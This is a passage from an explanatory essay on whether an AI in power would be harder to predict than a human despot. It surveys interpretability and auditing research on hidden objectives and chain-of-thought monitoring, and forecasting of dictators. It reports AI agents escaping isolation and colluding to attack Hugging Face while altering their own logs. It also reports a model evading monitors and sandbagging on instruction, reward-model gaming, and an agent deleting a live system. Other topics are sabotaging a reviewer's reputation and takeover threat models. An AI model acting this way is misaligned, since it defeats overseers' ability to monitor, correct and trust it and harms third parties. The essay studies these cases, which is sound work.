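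Researchers have also edited what a model appears to believe. Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layers of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can retrain one part of such a model so that it answers "Rome" and advises visitors to fly there. But Chalmers notes that the new belief is fragile, because the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when it has to name a tower in Rome.

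Both methods test one proposition at a time, and a researcher has to think of it first. They have also worked better for beliefs than for desires. Chalmers suggests extending the editing method to sentences such as "My goal is that ...", but this might find only what makes the model say it has a goal, which could differ from what drives its actions.

### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a proposition in advance. For any activation, their *Jacobian lens* lists the words that it generally disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. A network processes text in layers. Let *h* be an activation at one layer and *h*′ an activation at the final layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The researchers calculated

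*J* = the average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

over many positions in 1,000 texts. This measures how a small change in *h* usually affects the final layer. They multiply an activation by *J*, then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn final activations into words. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what an activation usually makes the model ready to say, whatever the model happens to say in one particular text.

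In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but as it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activity that the lens picks out. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic, where the work was done, says that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space therefore contains information that the model uses, although most of the network's processing takes place outside it.

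The lens also revealed things that models had left out of their answers. During safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's output mentioned nothing like them. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code.

Sometimes a model's internal representations of the words "fake" and "fictional" indicated that it had recognised a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model showed some malicious tendencies it had not shown before. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. The intervention itself may also have caused some of the bad behaviour, since it put the network into a state that might never occur naturally.

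These results are better evidence of concepts than of goals. "Manipulation" might appear because a model plans to manipulate someone, because it has noticed someone else doing so, or because it is trying not to. The researchers could interpret "secretly" and "trick" with some confidence because they knew how that model tended to behave. The lens also works best for concepts the model can express in one token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. It would miss a goal that shaped behaviour without ever being ready to be put into words.

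Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to finding something that works like a goal. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so they had helped cause it. But here too the researchers knew what to look for, because they had trained the model to state those principles.

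### An objective hidden from the auditors

A harder test is whether investigators can find a model's objective without being told what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, which are networks that rate answers during training in place of people. First they trained it on invented documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

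Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into simpler features that people can try to label.

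This was a success for auditing, but it doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the three teams also had the training data. Outside investigators often lack both, unlike a developer auditing its own model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A study of one model by four teams can't show how often auditing works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a goal of having users become emotionally attached. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then gave each model either milder or stronger training against admitting to its behaviour.

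The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Auditor's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
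| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Tools that did helped with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. How a model was trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

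Internal evidence made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. In other cases the auditor had good evidence and still failed. A model that cheated on impossible programming tasks had active features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked it general questions about coding and never guessed that it was cheating.

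Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. Their scoring makes the auditor look more successful than it would be in practice, since a developer with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right. But a more capable auditor might do better than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even in 2025. It is also unclear how far the results apply to goals, since one of the 14 behaviours, becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, is a habit rather than something a model tries to achieve. The researchers add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

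### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* is much easier to read than activations, and models sometimes state a motive explicitly in it, but it may leave out what caused the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, evidently because of it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

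The chain of thought may be more reliable on difficult tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its steps has to put some of its real reasoning into the text. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that supported monitoring the chain of thought for this reason but, Gizmodo reports, called such monitoring "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The new model has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI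 found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside text that appeared to be about something else, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These tests show what Astra can do when told to, but they don't show what goals it has. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The test results make the lower flag count hard to interpret. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that put less evidence of misbehaviour there would receive fewer flags even if its behaviour had not improved.

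New model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

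### Asking the model

Investigators can also ask a model why it did something. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared one such explanation with the model's internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human text, but to do it in some other way. Nisbett and Wilson's passers-by similarly gave plausible reasons for choosing one of four identical pairs of stockings.

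Models have some access to their own states. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time, and rarely reported one when nothing had been added. The *AuditBench* models often disclosed their hidden behaviours before the researchers trained them not to, which suggests that they also had some access to information about themselves.

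A confession isn't proof either. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make the models more honest, the models often produced confessions to misbehaviour they had never been trained to show. The auditor then pursued these false leads, which helps explain why this tool did worse than ordinary conversation. Self-reports are most useful as a source of hypotheses that an investigator can test in other ways.

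### Reconstructing a motive after the Hugging Face attack

When a real AI misbehaves, investigators have no planted objective to check their conclusions against. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

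The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

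The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it, question it, or experiment on its internals. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote and did.

They looked most closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

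| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
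| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to act mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or earlier records. Levine described the attack as a goal that another agent had given the attackers, but only a quarter of this group seem to have acted even partly because of an assignment.

The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion that they were interested in the scorer. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. They kept looking because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had. Their chains of thought revealed this false belief. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded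 that they didn't care about their scores.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about these figures. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

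The agents had also altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations investigators found were all small and easy to spot. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, where they often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. This openness makes their stated motives more believable than if they had expected someone to judge them by their reasoning.

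Other explanations remain possible. Some agents ran experiments that ruined their own chances and could only help others, which seems inconsistent with wanting a high score for themselves. But several reasoned that their own attempts had probably already failed, so they had little to lose. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

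Even if the investigators are right about the scorer, learning how it worked was a means to another goal. The agents might have wanted a passing score for its own sake or wanted to finish their assigned task, and the records don't show which. Knowing how training produced the behaviour might help, but the investigation didn't cover that or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

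### Can interpretability provide assurance?

Some interpretability researchers doubt their methods will ever reliably show that a model has no dangerous goal. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the tools make errors whose size is hard to measure, and that failing to find deception does not show there is none. Arvan intends his claimed proof to cover internal evidence too.

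The *AuditBench* results give a rough idea of how much reassurance an audit could provide. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful hidden objective, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If *p* is the original probability and *d* is the chance that the audit finds an objective that exists, the probability that the model has one despite a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

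A clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.5% if *d* is 58%, the success rate of the best tool, but only to about 8% if *d* is 22%, roughly the average for the hardest models. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for a goal that emerged during ordinary training.

Audit tools tend to fail on the same models, so running more audits helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If they were, a second audit with a 58% chance of success would bring the probability down to about 2%. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points.

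Nanda nevertheless thinks interpretability is worth using as one safeguard among several, since the alternatives are unreliable too. A tool that reads activations may detect something missing from a model's chain of thought, and the chain of thought may explain otherwise baffling behaviour. Arvan's argument rules out only certainty, so internal evidence can still be useful.

Unlike past behaviour, internal evidence might also distinguish a model that is always honest from one that is honest only until it gains power. One way to look for the difference is to remove the model's representation that it is being tested. If the model stayed honest, its developers would have some evidence that its honesty doesn't depend on being watched. They would still have to check that the intervention had worked and that the model had no other way of telling it was being tested.

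## How well can human despots be predicted?

Nobody can record everything that happens in a dictator's brain, or return him to the same starting state to see whether he decides differently. Yet people often assume tyrants are predictable because they are human. Everyone has felt vanity, greed and fear, so a ruler who acts on them seems familiar in a way that an AI may not.

The assumption that human despots are predictable covers predictions of very different difficulty. An observer might predict a ruler's broad aims, such as staying in power or recovering lost territory; his methods, such as paying the army well and jailing his rivals; or a particular decision, such as whether he will invade a neighbour this winter. Observers predict aims and methods much better than particular decisions, and their success is only partly due to the ruler being human.

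### What observers have to go on

A despot needs food and sleep, fears pain and usually wants to go on living. Observers can infer that much from their own minds, but inferring more this way is risky. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected. Six months later Hitler broke the Munich Agreement and occupied Prague.

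A ruler's biography and his record of speech and action are better evidence. For example, Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s that Germany should take land in the east. Observers can also compare a ruler with hundreds of earlier ones, and they know that he will die. In rich countries, a man of 80 has roughly a 6% chance of dying within the year.

A despot needs soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and police to make arrests. Their own interests limit what he can do, and some of them tell outsiders what he is planning.

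### Paying for loyalty

*Selectorate theory* explains how this dependence shapes a ruler's methods. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A dictator may hold elections with millions of voters but depend on a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party officials.

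A leader can spend the state's money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for the coalition. Dividing $100 million among 100 supporters gives each $1 million, but dividing it among five million gives each $20, so a leader who needs that many supporters would do better to build roads. The theory therefore predicts more corruption where coalitions are small and better public services where they are large.

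A rival can try to buy the leader's supporters by offering them everything in his first year. But he can't credibly promise to keep them on, because once in power he can choose his own coalition from the whole selectorate. If the selectorate has *S* members and the coalition has *W*, a defector's chance of a lasting place is *W*/*S*. In a simplified version of the model with private rewards only, let δ be the value that a supporter puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. The leader keeps his supporters' loyalty if he spends at least this share of his revenue on them:

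(1 − δ) / (1 − δ*W*/*S*).

If δ is 0.9, the share is about 10% when the coalition is a hundredth of the selectorate and 53% when it is nine-tenths. A dictator therefore does best with a small coalition of people he could easily replace, and the theory predicts that he will try to create one.

The calculation depends on supporters expecting the leader to be in power next year. A leader who is old or ill can't promise that, so his supporters have less reason to stay loyal. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe, who was 93, days after he dismissed a vice-president with strong support among its officers.

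An observer can make all these predictions without knowing anything about a ruler's childhood, but their accuracy is less certain. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that most of the book's statistical results disappeared when they controlled properly for democracy, though the theory's creators replied with new tests that supported it. A dictator's coalition is also hard to measure because he doesn't disclose whose support he needs to stay in power.

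Even if the theory is right, it is little help in predicting how a dictator will spend the money he has left after paying for loyalty. The dictator in the example has 90% of his revenue left, which he could spend on palaces or on a war.

### How dictators lose power

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) describes two threats every dictator faces, one from the people he rules and one from the elites who help him rule. Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and found that the elites are more dangerous.

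| How the leader lost power | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Coup | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

These figures leave out dictators who died naturally in office or stepped down under the rules, so the share of all dictators who fall to coups is lower than two-thirds. Still, if a dictator is overthrown, his colleagues are more likely to have done it than a crowd. Dictators seem to know this, which makes some of their methods predictable, such as setting up rival security services to watch one another.

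The figures are much less useful for predicting when a particular dictator will fall. Even an observer who knew a coup was under way would be unsure of the result. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Patterns also change over time. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* describes revolt as a growing threat to autocrats. This affects predictions of what comes next, because democracy followed 45% of the revolts that brought down an autocrat between 1950 and 2012, but only 10% of the successful coups.

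### Langer's forecast of Hitler's death

The best-known attempt to predict a despot from his psychology is a 1943 study of Hitler by the American psychoanalyst Walter Langer, written for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. Langer's team interviewed everyone they could find who had met Hitler and gathered more than 11,000 pages of material, according to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*.

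The study's last chapter, *Hitler's Probable Behavior in the Future*, considers eight ways in which Hitler's career might end. Langer thought suicide the most plausible and death in battle a real possibility. He thought escape to a neutral country extremely unlikely and capture by the Allies the least likely of all. He also expected Hitler to rage more often, appear less in public and perhaps shut himself away in his mountain retreat, the Eagle's Nest. Hitler did withdraw from public view, and he shot himself in a bunker in Berlin on 30 April 1945. In *American Psychologists and Wartime Research on Germany, 1941-1945* (1992), Hoffman accepts the bunker as a substitute for the Eagle's Nest and calls the forecasts a strong, though not definitive, argument for the value of Langer's research.

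Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. Langer expected Hitler to stage the most dramatic death scene he could think of, but Hitler died behind a closed door, and German radio claimed that he had fallen fighting. Langer also thought the chance that the army would depose Hitler and set up a government to seek peace was "extremely remote". A group of officers tried much the same thing in July 1944, and their bomb nearly killed him.

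It is hard to say how much psychoanalysis contributed to the successful forecast. Langer's reasons included Hitler's frequent threats to kill himself and his public contempt for the Kaiser, who had fled to Holland in 1918. Anyone who had followed Hitler's career could have used the same evidence. Hitler also had few choices by the end, since Soviet troops were close to the bunker and hardly any country would have taken him in. But other Nazi leaders facing defeat chose differently, so knowing something about Hitler in particular was useful. Hermann Göring surrendered to the Americans, and Heinrich Himmler tried to slip away under a false name.

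Langer's success looks less impressive beside the forgotten forecasts. In a 1942 study for the same agency, the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson suggested that Hitler's worst punishment might be finding himself unable to commit suicide when the time came. The psychologist Henry Murray listed death in battle, insanity and suicide as the most probable outcomes, and Hoffman complains that he refused to choose among them. Yet an online summary of Murray's report (1943) credits him with correctly predicting that suicide was most likely. Business Insider's *Here's what US intelligence thought could happen to Hitler in 1943* recounts that Murray also imagined Hitler blowing himself up with dynamite, leaping into a giant funeral pyre or using a silver bullet.

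If three people each picked one of Langer's eight outcomes at random, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of them picked suicide. Langer did better than guess, but anyone who remembers only the successful forecaster will overestimate what profiling can do. People can also remember a forecast as more precise than it was. The CIA says Langer predicted that Hitler would kill himself "just before the German surrender", but Langer gave no timing in his chapter.

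Later profilers relied less on psychoanalysis. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed a method that uses leaders' unscripted answers to questions to score them on seven traits, including distrust of others and belief in their own ability to control events. The scores may suggest whether a leader will listen to unwelcome advice, but that is not enough to predict what he will decide.

### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

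In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. In its final report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, the group tried to explain what Saddam Hussein had been doing.

The chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Saddam's main goal from 1991 was to end United Nations sanctions while keeping his regime secure. He wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions were gone, chiefly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and had deterred the American-led coalition from going further in 1991. Observers who thought he wanted such weapons were therefore right, but they were wrong to infer that he had them.

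Duelfer told the US Senate, in testimony quoted by the Acronym Institute, that Saddam had deliberately left open whether he had weapons of mass destruction to deter Iran. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* explains that this put Saddam in a bind, because he also needed to convince Western governments that the weapons were gone. Observers could see him obstructing inspectors, but he might have done that either to hide weapons or to hide the fact that he had none.

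Better spies in Baghdad might not have settled whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RFE/RL reports that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002. Even Saddam may have had some doubt, because frightened scientists had always told him that the next wonder weapon was nearly ready. Observers can usually learn more about a despot because he depends on other people, but in this case those people could have passed on their own mistakes.

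The Carnegie Endowment says that intelligence agencies find capabilities easier to assess than intentions. In Iraq, intentions were easier to assess. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer admitted that he too had expected to find more, and said that Saddam's decision to readmit inspectors had been a "key indicator" that he had no large stockpiles.

The Duelfer report's explanation may be partly wrong. Its main witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution, and many of them blamed people who were dead or had fled. Saddam had no written plan for reviving the weapons, so the investigators inferred his intention largely from what his lieutenants said they had understood. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that the regime was deliberately bluffing. She argues that it tried to show that the weapons were gone, but feared the consequences of admitting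 earlier lies and couldn't fully control the officials who were supposed to cooperate.

Saddam often misjudged his own situation. He badly underestimated how much he would lose by invading Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. Someone who knew his aims and could estimate those losses accurately might have predicted that he would invade neither country.

### Putin and Ukraine

*TRIP Snap Poll I* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues) surveyed international relations scholars at American universities from 24 to 27 February 2014, during a political crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% expected Russian forces to intervene, the political science site Good Authority reports. The day after the poll closed, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea.

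In the winter of 2021–22, the same project, TRIP, asked international relations scholars whether Russia would use force within a year against Ukraine's military or in new parts of Ukraine. 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the question wasn't specifically about a full-scale invasion, so "yes" would have been correct even if Russia had launched only a limited operation. In late January 2022, 62% of American adults in *Daily Survey* (2022) thought it very or fairly likely that Russia would invade Ukraine within two years.

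Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. A few weeks later, Taiwan News wrote that a poll like the scholars' had "predicted Russia's invasion". It did not mention that 44% of respondents had not said yes, or that answering "yes" committed a respondent to little.

Governments also disagreed about whether Putin would invade Ukraine. President Biden said shortly before the invasion that he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war, and American officials said that Russian commanders had received their orders, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*. The Ukrainian government and French military intelligence doubted until the end that a full invasion was coming. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, later said French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options.

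The French correctly judged how much Russia would lose by invading, but they wrongly assumed that Putin could see it. As with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, knowing the goal was not enough to predict the choice. Putin's broad aim was known, because he had published a long essay in July 2021 denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. But the essay didn't show whether he thought an army could achieve that aim quickly.

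American intelligence seems to have predicted Putin's decision to invade Ukraine by watching the people he depended on, without any special insight into his mind. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that the United States probably couldn't read his own communications and more likely intercepted those of others in his government and army. He had to give orders to start a large invasion, and each order meant that more people knew. Satellite images also showed the troops gathering at the border.

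American officials predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but they were less successful at predicting the result. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but Russia never took the city. A weak chess player watching a grandmaster has the opposite problem, because he can predict who will win but not the moves.

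### How accurate are political experts?

People tend to choose famous cases like these because of how they ended. Philip Tetlock avoided this bias by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the results. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had 284 experts give probabilities for tens of thousands of possible political and economic outcomes over nearly two decades. On average, they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that projected past trends forward. When they called an outcome impossible or nearly so, it happened about 15% of the time. Experts on a country were no better at forecasting its future than experts on other subjects.

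Tetlock also asked some of the experts to recall their earlier forecasts. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they had actually given. So some reputations for foresight may be partly due to honest mistakes of memory. Vague wording also helps forecasters keep such reputations, since nobody can check whether "most plausible" meant 30% or 90%.

Later results were more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found amateurs who consistently did well on questions about world events, mostly questions that would be settled within about a year. These "superforecasters" usually started with how often similar events had happened before, then made many small adjustments as news came in. To predict a dictator this way, a forecaster would start with how other dictators have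 behaved and then consider his personality.

### The person and the position

Tetlock's questions covered every kind of government, but despots might be harder to predict than other leaders, especially in *personalist* regimes, where power belongs to one leader rather than a party or an army. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that dictators whose colleagues couldn't hold them to account started more military conflicts than civilian regimes with collective leadership, which were about as cautious as democracies. This doesn't show that those dictators were harder to predict, because an observer who knew about the higher rate of conflict could allow for it, and Weeks did not compare how accurately people forecast the two kinds of regime.

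The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found more direct evidence that the individual matters. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards could show the effect of replacing the leader. Growth changed significantly after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no such effect for democratic leaders. A prediction based only on a dictator's position will therefore miss some effects of who the dictator is.

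Nobody has measured exactly how much of a despot's predictability comes from his psychology. The evidence suggests that his position explains most of what observers can predict about his methods, because almost any ruler who depends on an army has reason to pay it and to watch its generals. His position also explains why he wants to stay in power. His other aims are more personal, and observers learn them mainly from what he has said and done. His particular decisions also depend on his beliefs, including false ones, and observers can learn little about those beliefs just from knowing that he is human.

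Power makes a despot harder to predict. A ruler who can ignore his colleagues is freer to act on his private aims and mistakes, so the actions of earlier rulers in his position are a poorer guide to what he will do. But he still needs people to carry out his orders, and that is how the Americans learned of Putin's orders.

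## Would a single AI in power be harder to predict than a despot?

A single AI in power here means one agent, or many copies acting as one, with at least as much control over a country as a despot has. It might not need people to carry out its orders. Its copies could fly drones, collect taxes and read everyone's messages, and none of them would have a reason to talk to a foreign spy. No AI has ever held power like this, so comparing one with despots means combining evidence about present systems with guesses about later ones.

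### What observers would lose

Observers know some of a despot's needs because they share them. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 forum post by the researcher Tom Davidson, lists some advantages of being ruled by Stalin instead of "Clippy", a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips. A human ruler has to sleep, wants approval, will die and has a single body that other people can harm. Observers can also use these facts to predict the ruler's behavior, since they can expect him to guard his body and make sure he gets approval. An AI needs electricity, chips and cooling, and if its goals reach far into the future, it has reason to protect its supply. An observer could therefore predict how it would try to stay in power, but not what it would use the power for.

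Most despots hold lesser offices first, and people can see how they behave as their power grows. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. By December, Lenin wrote that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not always use it with enough caution. An AI's developers may have a far more complete record of its past than anyone had of Stalin's, including every example it learned from. But nearly all of that record would date from when the AI had little power, and it might go from assistant to ruler too quickly for anyone to observe how it behaves in between.

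Someone forecasting a dictator's fall can start with the hundreds of dictators who have already fallen, but no AI has ruled before. The nearest substitute would be older versions of the same model, which never held power either.

A single AI in power would be harder to predict than a despot, probably mainly because it wouldn't depend on other people. A despot who has to pay generals and instruct officials is limited in what he can do, and some of those people reveal his plans. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that human rulers could also escape this dependence if they had an AI workforce loyal only to them. A despot with such a workforce would be hard to predict for the same reason, so only part of the difference comes from the ruler being an AI.

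Rivals make a ruler easier to predict by making some actions too dangerous. During the Cold War, each superpower could be fairly confident that the other would not invade its territory, whatever it thought of the other's intentions, because an invasion could have led to nuclear war. An AI without serious rivals would face fewer limits like this, so its actions would depend more on its goals, which observers would know least about.

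A despot's death can end his policies. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. An AI doesn't have to die, and it could pass its goals on to whatever replaced it. People who knew those goals could make better long-range forecasts about the AI than about any human dynasty, but if they had misjudged the goals, they couldn't count on a change of ruler to limit the damage.

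### Methods built for human adversaries

Professional analysts would have trouble for similar reasons. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether threat intelligence, the work of finding out who is attacking computer systems and why, could detect an AI that had escaped human control. It drew on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety.

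Analysts usually infer an attacker's goals from its ideology, finances, political alliances or past operations. One interviewee explained that even when a group of Russian-backed hackers is newly discovered, analysts can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants. They would have nothing comparable for a rogue AI, which the interviewee called "a decontextualised threat" and compared to an alien invasion. Another interviewee pointed out that an AI might pursue something that defenders don't look for because they can't imagine anyone wanting it.

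Bollinger and colleagues think the comparison with aliens goes too far for many likely cases. An AI installed by a bank or defence ministry has stated objectives, known access and human supervisors, so investigators can treat it much as they would a disloyal employee. An AI that came to power might well have started in a place like this. Its original assignment would be a clue to its goals, though a weaker one as the AI moved further beyond that assignment.

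One example Bollinger and colleagues give of a goal that analysts would find hard to read is not very convincing. An agent tried to damage a reviewer's reputation after the reviewer rejected its code. They say this doesn't resemble the behaviour described in models of human attackers, but many people whose work was rejected have wanted to do the same. An incident at Amazon's cloud business is a better example, because an investigator would have found no grudge or bribe behind it. In December 2025, according to the same paper, a coding agent there was given a routine fault to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

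Bollinger and colleagues recommend that analysts rely more on what they can observe and less on what they think an AI wants. An AI that acquires computers or copies itself leaves traces in network records, whatever its goal. Other warning signs are work far more thorough than the task requires and great skill applied to a trivial objective. These signs might reveal that an AI had escaped control, but they would be less useful once it ruled openly and people wanted to know what it would do next. Observers could still watch what it built, as they watched Russian troops gather near Ukraine.

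The paper's proposals were untested when it appeared in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face a month later suggests that AIs can sometimes be easier to investigate than human attackers, because investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, and criminal gangs rarely leave records as useful.

### What could favour the AI

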